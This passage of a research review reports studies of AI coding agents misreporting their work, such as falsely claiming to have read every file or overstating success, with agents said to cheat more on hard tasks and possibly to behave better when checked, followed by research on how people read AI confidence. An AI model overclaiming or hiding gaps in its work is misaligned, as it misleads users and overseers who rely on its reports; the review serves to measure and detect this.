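- In 19.6%, the agent admitted the gap. Claude Opus 5, for example, reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and described a large group of unread proofs as the main gap in its review.
- In 27.5%, the agent left out the gap without making a false claim, which Smyth and colleagues call an *omission*. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it never opened 85 of them. Compiling a file doesn't require the agent to read it.
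- In 52.8%, the agent claimed a complete review, which is an *explicit overclaim*. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

Smyth and colleagues call both omissions and explicit overclaims misleading, and their 80.4% figure combines the two. The agents had been asked to describe the scope of their review, so the unopened third of the files was relevant even in a report too short to mention everything.

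Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 59% of its incomplete runs and disclosed the gap in the rest. Grok 4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 10% of its incomplete runs but didn't mention the gap in another 66%. A test that counted only explicit false claims would make Grok look far more honest than Opus, although Opus told the user about the gap more often.

In these results, at most 47% of agents' claims to have read everything were true. Agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. Even if they claimed completeness in all 366 complete runs, only 366 of 775 claims would be true.

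### Does a false claim hide real problems?

An agent might skip files because they don't matter. To test this, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each job, such as a payment system that stored full card numbers or a backup that reported success while failing. They recorded in advance which lines an agent would need to read to find each defect.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
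|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. The main reason is probably that they hadn't read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence and 1.8% of the others.

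Agents that admitted a gap in their coverage missed the most defects, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where defects were especially hard to find. The result also shows that honesty about coverage doesn't indicate a thorough review. But readers of an honest report know which files still need checking.

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when they delegate parts of the job to other agents, called subagents. They ran six models 600 times with subagents forbidden and 600 times with subagents required. Delegation raised the share of planted defects that agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading also rose, from 80.7% to 93.8%.

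With delegation, users would have been misled less often overall. Misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 out of 600 because incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that delegation makes agents less honest. The reviews that stayed incomplete may have been unusual, which makes the two percentages hard to compare.

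These rates probably don't apply to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files with scattered evidence because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which could have made the results worse for Claude models. The judge gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of the incomplete runs, but it could have been consistently wrong.

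### Work reports in real projects

Yang and colleagues studied work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents. To find out what kinds of false or unsupported claims agents make, they looked for cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent then admitted the problem. They checked each disputed claim against the agent's records and sorted 339 of them into four categories.

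| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent announced that all the changes were in place, but it had missed the form controls that the page actually used. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 unfinished tasks when there were ten. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without ruling out the others. |
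| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent said its fix was part of a set of changes that had been merged an hour before the fix existed. |

Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%. The shares also overrepresent mistakes that users notice, because a programmer will soon discover that a page doesn't work but may never find out that an explanation was wrong.

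Many of the overstated claims accompanied real work. In one case, an agent tested a plugin using a stand-in for its host program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. The agent had reported the test result accurately, but the test couldn't show whether the plugin would start in the real program.

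In the separate random sample of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) had at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

"Unfaithful" covers both false claims and claims that the records merely fail to support. The audio component, for instance, may have caused the silence. The share of reports with a false claim could therefore be lower than 37.24%. It could also be higher, because the researchers couldn't settle some claims and may have overlooked others. The programmer should treat an unsupported claim as one that nobody has checked yet, even if it turns out to be true.

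The sample comes from public projects whose developers chose to share their logs, so it may not represent work inside companies. It may also be missing sessions that users abandoned, which probably went worst.

### The cost of a bad report

After a user challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took very long. These times exclude the gaps in which the user read and thought about the agent's answer, so they leave out much of the user's own time.

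However, the false report didn't cause all of this work, since someone would have had to finish the job even if the agent had reported that it was unfinished. The false report itself caused only the delay before the user noticed and any harm done in the meantime. Yang and colleagues didn't measure either.

A language model labelled 40.3% of the users' messages in these cases as expressing dissatisfaction, compared with 17.9% in other conversations. Some of it was probably about the broken software.

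Software can catch many unfaithful claims before a person relies on them. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the agent's log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

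These figures depend on the researchers' own annotations, which may share some of the detector's errors. The detector can also be too strict. It flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because the agent hadn't checked that the file existed. The command normally creates that file, so the annotators accepted the claim.

### What developers report about their own models

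Some AI companies now measure a model's false reports before releasing it and publish the results in system cards, which describe the model's abilities and risks. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours OpenAI found in coding work.

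Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Smyth and colleagues point out that, according to the same card, Opus 5 sometimes passes on subagents' claims without verifying them.

Anthropic ran a test closer to OverclaimBench on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. It gave the model the log of a coding job that contained failures a user would probably miss, such as tests that hadn't passed, and asked for a summary. The model failed to disclose the problems only 3.7% of the time, whereas Opus 5 misled the user in 59% of incomplete reviews. But Opus 4.8's task may also have been easier, because a failed test appears in the log, while an agent that skips a file has to notice that something is missing.

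OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks. To estimate how often the model would misbehave in practice, the company simulated its use on real coding tasks from its employees. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the most common type of misbehaviour occurred in about 0.25% of tasks. In OverclaimBench, by contrast, the three GPT-5.6 models falsely claimed to have done a complete review in 106 of 300 runs, or 35%.

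Both figures could be correct. OpenAI's simulation covered ordinary tasks, many of which may give an agent little opportunity to overclaim, while Smyth and colleagues deliberately chose long and tedious jobs. The rate also depends on what the checker can detect. The final message alone doesn't show whether the agent opened every file. The most relevant rate for a programmer deciding how far to trust an agent is the one for jobs like hers, checked against the full log.

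METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, also provides some evidence from outside the companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot study of risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Smyth and colleagues cite the report's finding that agents sometimes invented accomplishments or presented them misleadingly, and cheated more on the hardest tasks. They suspect that training encourages this by rewarding reports that look successful.

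### Errors and lies

Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent, and the measures in the other two main studies don't depend on intent either. An agent that lost track of its work would get the same score as one that set out to mislead if both wrote the same report.

The cause of a false report is often unclear. In one test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a proof with a faulty step and asked it to approve the proof. In the runs where it did, the model restated the step correctly without mentioning the change, and claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and described the usual version instead of the one in the file. Whatever the cause, a mathematician who relied on the report would have accepted a faulty proof.

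Intent matters more when someone wants to predict how an agent will behave outside the test. An agent that lost track of its files in a test will probably do so in real work too. But an agent that misleads people deliberately might be more careful when it suspects someone is checking, and in that case the rate in OverclaimBench would be lower than the rate in real work.

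## How do people read the confidence an AI expresses?

People generally believe an AI more when it sounds sure and less when it hedges. But they also believe it more when its answers are longer, and they tend to overestimate how often it is right. These errors add to any error in the model's own confidence. The models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) stated 88% confidence on average and got 79% of their answers right, so a reader who trusted the stated confidence would overestimate their accuracy by 9 percentage points. Many answers give no number, so the reader has to guess the model's confidence from the wording.

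### From the model's probabilities to the reader's estimate

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in AI answers with the models' internal confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers measured internal confidence using answer probabilities for the exam questions and P(True) for the trivia, then had each model explain its answers. The 301 participants, all living in the United States, each judged answers to 40 questions. They saw the question and the model's explanation, but not its internal confidence, and estimated the probability that its answer was right.

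The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's internal confidence in two ways. The *calibration gap* is the difference in how well calibrated the two are, measured with ECE. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, measured with AUROC.

| Model | Source of the estimate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.751 |
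| GPT-3.5 | People, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| GPT-3.5 | People, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | Internal confidence | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| PaLM 2 | People, default explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| PaLM 2 | People, matched wording | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | Internal confidence | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| GPT-4o mini | People, default explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| GPT-4o mini | People, matched wording | 0.111 | 0.689 |

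The default explanations are the ones a model wrote when the researchers simply asked it to explain its answer. People who read them were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the model's internal confidence distinguished them much better. On the exam questions, readers also rated the answers as much more accurate than they were.

The choice of questions might have exaggerated the calibration gap. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the whole range of internal confidence, so they included more hard ones than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% of the full trivia sample right but only 63% of the selected questions, so someone who knew its usual accuracy would have overestimated its score on the selected questions by 22 points. But this can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which got 51% of all the exam questions right and 50% of the selected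 ones, yet was the model for which people's ECE was highest. Nor does it explain the discrimination gap, since AUROC doesn't depend on whether estimates are too high overall.

Participants who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the AI's answers on it. In the exam experiments, participants also had to answer the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

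GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are now several generations old, and GPT-4o mini is not recent either, so the sizes of these gaps may not hold for current models. Newer models get more answers right, which would shrink the overestimation even if people read their answers the same way. There is less reason to expect people to respond differently to wording and length.

### Hedges and length

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, whatever their internal confidence. They also varied the length of the explanations, and GPT-3.5's had a median of 115 words in the long version and 34 in the short one. A third version contained only the answer and the expression of confidence, usually about nine words.

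With all three models, people's estimates were lowest for "not sure" and highest for "sure". Longer explanations also made people more confident but didn't help them spot errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Both scores are low partly because the researchers assigned the hedges without regard to whether there was reason to doubt the model's answer.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence by reanalyzing only the cases in these results where the two already matched. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" explanations when internal confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones, as the table shows.

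However, no participant used a chatbot that hedged in this way, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 falls from 0.69 to 0.65 and the ECE rises from 0.15 to 0.20, which is still better than with the default explanations.

Telling a model to sound unsure can also change what it argues. One question was what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered "velocity", but when asked for a short, unsure explanation, it wrote that it was not sure and then endorsed a wrong answer. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, which should limit this problem. The results were similar.

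Matched wording didn't lead people to choose better answers. They could recognise a doubtful answer, but most didn't know enough to replace it with a good one. The programmer with a doubtful patch is in a better position because she can spend 15 minutes checking it.

The wording of a hedge also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which hedges beginning "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong AI answers. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective, although it expresses much the same doubt.

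### What "very likely" means

A hedge can mislead even when the model uses it consistently, because the model and the reader may attach different probabilities to it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared the values that people and GPT-4o attach to such phrases. They pooled older psychology studies in which participants gave the phrases numerical values. To estimate GPT-4o's values, they had it answer science questions using phrases from a list, then fitted a value to each phrase so that together the values best predicted which answers were right.

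| Phrase | Fitted value for GPT-4o | Value people give it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 100% | 92% |
| Sure | 84% | 83% |
| I think | 71% | 63% |
| Almost certain | 68% | 92% |
| Very likely | 36% | 85% |
| Likely | 0% | 66% |

GPT-4o appears to use "almost certain" for a probability of 68%. If a coding agent did the same, a programmer would read the phrase as 92% and merge the patch unchecked, although at 68% she should check it.

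The fitted values describe how the phrases relate to right answers, which may differ from the definitions the model would give if asked. They also look too extreme to be literal probabilities. A value of 0% for "likely" would mean that GPT-4o is wrong every time it writes the word, which is hard to believe. That value may come from a handful of wrong answers, since the researchers used only 300 questions from each dataset to fit the values. Their method also pulls the values for similarly spelled phrases towards each other, so an unusually low result for "likely" could have lowered the value for "very likely".

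The order of the phrases is probably more informative than the numbers. People read "almost certain" as far more confident than "I think", but GPT-4o's answers were about equally reliable with either phrase. Separately, when Duan and colleagues scored GPT-4o's phrases on school mathematics problems using the confidence values people assign to them, the AUROC was 0.41. A reader who trusted the more confident-sounding answers would have done slightly worse than one who chose at random. Values fitted to the model's own answers raised the AUROC to about 0.6.

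Replacing phrases with percentages doesn't remove the ambiguity. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about confidence labels. Some thought a percentage meant the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One participant took high confidence to mean that the AI had checked its own work: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that."

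These readings lead to different decisions. If an AI attaches a confidence of 85% to a biography with ten claims, a reader who thinks the figure is the share of accurate claims will expect one or two errors. A reader who thinks it is the chance that the whole biography is right will usually expect none. A reader who thinks the AI has verified the text has no reason to look for errors.

### Labels and highlighted words

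People say they want chatbots to indicate their confidence. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American users, and 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked its answers. They more often searched online or looked at the sources it gave.

The researchers then showed each of 5,151 people one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong, such as advice to water the plant every day. Most participants also saw an indication of high or low confidence, such as a text label, a figure of 85% or 30%, or a sentence about how much sources agreed.

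On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers labeled high confidence at 3.77 and those labeled low confidence at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62, so the labels influenced their ratings about as much as the answers' correctness did. The labels had a similar influence on ratings of right and wrong answers. Because the researchers assigned the labels independently of whether the answers were right, the labels couldn't have helped anyone find errors. The labels weren't very persuasive in this experiment, but the effects might be larger for someone who had to act on an answer about a dose.

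Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed displays on people who could check the answers by following links or searching the web before deciding. They gave 192 American graduates eight difficult medical questions with answers by GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. Another saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A fourth saw the answer with a red background behind words to which the model had given a low probability.

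The red highlighting made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% without any display. The other two displays had no significant effect on agreement, but both made people less confident in their own answers. None of the displays significantly changed the share of questions people got right, which ranged from 62% to 66%.

People who saw the diagram searched the web less, on 25% of questions instead of 34%. They also clicked fewer links, but the paper's figures for links are inconsistent, so the size of that drop is uncertain. Villavicencio and colleagues interpret this as a shift from independent checking to reliance on the AI. But people with the diagram searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 16% of those it got right, while the group without a display showed no significant difference between the two. The diagram may therefore have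 helped people skip searches they didn't need, even if the searches they did make didn't improve their answers.

Besides their level of detail, these displays differed in colour, layout, amount of text and the type of confidence measure they used. The highlighting showed word probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used numerical confidence ratings from the model's written output. Word probabilities vary with phrasing, and every word of a false statement may have a high probability. Some participants found the highlighting useful for seeing what needed checking, but opinions of it were more divided than opinions of the other displays.

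### More agreement without better judgement

To find out whether a confidence display helps people detect errors, researchers need to measure separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If half the answers are right, the share of correct judgements is 50% plus half the difference between these two rates. A display that raises both rates equally therefore makes people agree with the AI more often but doesn't change how accurately they judge its answers.

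In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) made this comparison for explanations, which can make an answer seem reliable without mentioning confidence. They took problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited high-school graduates, who usually couldn't solve the problems but knew enough science to follow an explanation. Each participant judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

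| Experiment | What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | One uncertainty score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Diagram of arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |
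| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Palod and colleagues | The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

With the highlighted words, people accepted about 6 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers, which is the clearest case of more agreement without better judgement.

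Whether that does any harm depends on how reliable the AI is. In the experiment half the answers were wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same shift would add almost 5 points to the share of correct judgements, because there would be far more right answers to accept. The time lost to each kind of mistake matters too. The programmer wastes 15 minutes if she checks a good patch, and loses an extra 85 if she merges a bad one instead of checking it. A display that makes her equally more likely to merge good and bad patches therefore helps only if more than 85% of them work, and in that case she could merge every patch without checking.

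Palod and colleagues conclude that a model's reasoning and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures support this only weakly. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers than those who saw no explanation, but almost the same share of wrong ones. Seeing an argument for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 58%, but raised acceptance of right ones by much more. The group with no explanation also had the highest rate of what the researchers call *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, at 47% compared with 41% to 44% in the other groups.

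People accepted wrong answers least often, 47% of the time, when they were shown arguments on both sides. This is promising because a useful display should make people less likely to accept wrong answers. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a drop of 7 points could easily be due to chance. People who saw the full reasoning were just as good overall at telling right answers from wrong ones.

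People are poor judges of how much an explanation helps them. Participants rated the argument for the answer as helpful 83% of the time, and the full reasoning 57% of the time. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct. This doesn't prove that helpful-looking reasoning misleads people, since some participants may have called it helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

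### What experienced players go by

People who know enough to question an AI's answer may have less need for its stated confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with 16 AI systems. On some questions, the players on a team agreed on a guess before seeing guesses from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation. They then gave a final answer. The players' first guesses were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%, while a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59% of the time.

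One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons players gave when they revised a guess. In 55% of cases they went along with two AIs that agreed, and in 35% they relied on their own knowledge. They relied on explanations in 4% of cases and on confidence scores in only 2%.

The players had good reason to ignore the scores, since they were right only 52% of the time when they followed them. The two AIs' scores weren't on a common scale, so a higher number from one didn't make it the better choice. In one game the players correctly guessed that nitrogen was the element midway between boron and fluorine. One AI agreed with 87% confidence, and the other answered carbon with 93%. The scores may have been a poor guide partly because the organisers had designed the questions to expose weaknesses in AI systems.

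Agreement was a better signal in these games, but it also misled players. If one AI repeated a team's wrong guess, the team failed to adopt an available correct answer 64.5% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct guess in more than 10% of cases, compared with 1.7% overall. Gor and colleagues also report that players who cited agreement as their reason were right every time, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Agreement is weak evidence when systems tend to make the same mistakes, as with the three coding models that mostly agreed in their forecasts and were mostly wrong.

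On other questions, the AI teammates could answer by themselves, and the players had to decide whether to let them. A team could mute an AI for the rest of the game, and the AI's recent accuracy best predicted whether the team muted it. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active.

Players tended to follow explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question. Better signs that an answer was right were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question and whether its reasoning was coherent, as judged by another language model. Pointing to specific evidence in the question was the only feature that mattered both for whether players followed an explanation and for whether its answer was right. In one case, an AI agreed with the players' guess at 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer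 at 80%. The players switched to the second answer, which was right, because its explanation cited the text of the question.

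## Can people learn to correct for an AI that misstates its confidence?

People can learn to correct for an overconfident AI within about 50 answers if they find out right after each answer whether it was correct. Users of chatbots and coding agents often find out much later or not at all, and there is little evidence that they learn nearly as well.

### Fifty answers with immediate feedback

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence. On each of 50 trials, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged the answer correct or wrong, immediately learned whether their judgement was right, and earned a cent if it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so nobody could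 do well by watching closely.

The researchers simulated four AIs and randomly assigned each participant to one. Every AI was right half the time, so a participant who always gave the same judgement would score about 50%.

| AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
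| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants at first accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones.

With the reversed AI, participants had to learn that high confidence signalled an error, and many never did. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of this group scored 60% or less, compared with fewer than 15% of participants with the other AIs.

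### How the learning works

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model in which people adjust two quantities. One is baseline trust, *b*, which raises or lowers belief in everything the AI says. The other is sensitivity to confidence, *w*, which determines how much difference the stated number makes:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of stated confidence

The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. A person with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 accepts the AI's stated probabilities unchanged. If *w* is 0, she ignores them, and if *w* is negative, she treats high confidence as evidence that the AI is wrong.

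After each answer, the person subtracts the accuracy she expected from the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) to get the prediction error. She changes *b* by the prediction error times a learning rate, and *w* by the prediction error times a learning rate times the log-odds of the stated confidence.

Suppose a person starts with the average values that Li and Steyvers estimated, *b* = 0.60 for baseline trust and *w* = 0.69 for sensitivity, and has a learning rate of 0.2 for both. When the AI states 90%, the log-odds of perceived accuracy are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, so she believes the answer at about 89%. If the answer is wrong, the prediction error is −0.89. Baseline trust falls to 0.60 − 0.2 × 0.89 = 0.42, and sensitivity falls to 0.69 − 0.2 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.30. The next time the AI states 90%, she believes it at about 75%. A right answer would have raised her belief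 only to about 90%, because she already expected the AI to be right.

The same error also raises her belief in an answer marked at 10%, from 29% to 44%, because her sensitivity has fallen.

Participants with the overconfident AI largely avoided this problem because, after an error, they adjusted their baseline trust much more than their sensitivity, with average learning rates of 0.46 and 0.05. At those rates, the error in the example would lower belief in a 90% answer to about 82% and belief in a 10% answer to about 25%. The person would become more sceptical of the AI in general but still take its stated confidence into account.

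These adjustments changed which answers people accepted. Someone with the average starting values expects the AI to be right whenever it states more than about 30% confidence. By the end, someone with the average values for the overconfident AI expects it to be right only when it states more than about 66%, still somewhat below the best cut-off, which Li and Steyvers give as 75%.

The participants who failed to learn from the reversed AI ended with an average sensitivity of about zero. They had stopped treating high confidence as a sign that the AI was right, but hadn't learned that it was more likely to be wrong when it was confident.

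The model matched 75% of individual judgements, but its percentages are less reliable as estimates of what people believed. Participants never gave a probability, so the model estimates one from how often they judged the AI to be right. Someone who was 89% sure the AI was right, and who always chose the more likely option, would judge it right every time, so the model would overestimate their belief.

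### Why real use is harder

The simulated AIs were unusually easy to learn from. Except for the reversed one, their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.998 before rounding. The overconfident AI was right about a quarter of the time when it stated 70% confidence and about 95% of the time when it stated 80%. Participants could therefore do very well by learning to accept any answer marked 80% or higher. Using the best rule would have made them 97% accurate.

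GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for its finished patches, by contrast, barely separated good patches from bad ones. The programmer could learn from experience to discount those estimates, but neither experience nor recalibration could show her which patches to check.

Small errors in confidence are also hard to notice. Suppose an AI states 95% confidence in every answer but is right 90% of the time. In 50 answers it will make five mistakes on average, rather than the two or three its stated confidence implies. About one time in nine, it will make no more than two, and the user will have no reason to suspect overconfidence. Participants in the experiment saw about 25 mistakes in 50 answers, so they had far more evidence to learn from.

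Li and Steyvers' participants also received feedback whichever judgement they made. In real use, the feedback people get depends on what they do. If the programmer merges a bad patch, she may discover the mistake when the software breaks. If she throws away a good patch because the agent sounded unsure, she may never find out that it would have worked. Outside the laboratory, people may therefore take longer to correct for underconfidence than for overconfidence, although participants corrected for both equally well in the experiment.

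### What happens without feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people need feedback to learn how reliable an AI is. Participants answered two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer.

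On the fifth question, participants switched to the adviser's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The last figure is high partly because participants were so unsure of their own answers to this question that they would have switched about 40% of the time by chance. On the fourth question, where they had been much surer, only 35% switched when the always-wrong adviser disagreed with them.

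Still, an adviser that is always wrong on two-option questions is as useful as one that is always right, since the listener can choose the other answer. Few participants seem to have used it that way. Participants noticed that it was unreliable, rating how often it was wrong at 5.6 out of 7, but they couldn't tell whether it was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

In later experiments, some participants received no feedback. Jones and colleagues report that people with feedback followed a consistently helpful AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, people followed the helpful AI 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, and the helpful AI showed no persuasive advantage. People apparently couldn't tell from the conversations alone which AI to trust.

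Ordinary chatbots don't usually argue for answers they have been told are wrong, and five conversations give people little experience with a chatbot. The experiments also measured trust in advice, not how people interpret stated confidence. Still, the experiments suggest that Li and Steyvers' results depend heavily on the feedback after every trial, which the two researchers list as a limitation.

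### Feedback that doesn't change what people say or do

Even with regular feedback, people often report the same opinion of an AI as before. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Participants made ten decisions in each task. After each one, they learned whether the AI had been right, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the rating didn't change.

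A person can learn from an AI's answer without changing her rating. Suppose she thinks the AI is right 80% of the time and gives that opinion as much weight as ten observed answers. A right answer should raise her estimate to 9/11, or 82%, and she might reasonably not bother to move a slider by two points. A wrong answer should lower it to 8/11, or 73%, which is harder to ignore. Consistent with this, participants were more likely to change their ratings when the outcome surprised them.

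When participants changed a rating, the change was on average close to the size this kind of calculation recommends. Across all cases, including the unchanged ratings, the average change was about half the recommended size. The first figure makes the people who changed ratings look somewhat better at adjusting than they were, because it leaves out every case in which someone should have changed a rating but didn't. Participants who never changed a rating ended each task an average of 29.5 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, while those who changed at least one ended 21.1 points away. The two groups had started at about the same distance.

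A person can also come to trust an AI more or less without changing how much she relies on it. Biswas and colleagues list this as a separate failure, but their analysis doesn't establish how often it happens. They report only that participants changed their ratings about as often after using the AI's answer (30% of the time) as after not using it (33%).

Experience can also make trust less accurate. According to *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), people who corrected a system on tasks with objectively right answers trusted it less and thought it less accurate, whether or not their corrections improved it. Correcting mistakes may make people remember them more than the improvement that follows.

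### Months of use

Studies of longer use track how trust and behaviour change, but they rarely record whether the AI's reliability justified the change. For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%, while the average rating of its reliability rose only from 4.1 to 4.9 on an eight-point scale. Use seems to have grown much more than trust, but the surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 respondents, partly different people each time, so the changes could reflect who responded.

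On the hardest of four mathematical problems, 47.8% of respondents gave the right answer, but the share who believed they had a correct solution was 34.6 points higher. The researchers asked about this belief only among respondents who had used ChatGPT on the problem, so the two shares may describe somewhat different people. If the gap is real, frequent use hadn't taught these respondents to recognise wrong solutions to hard problems.

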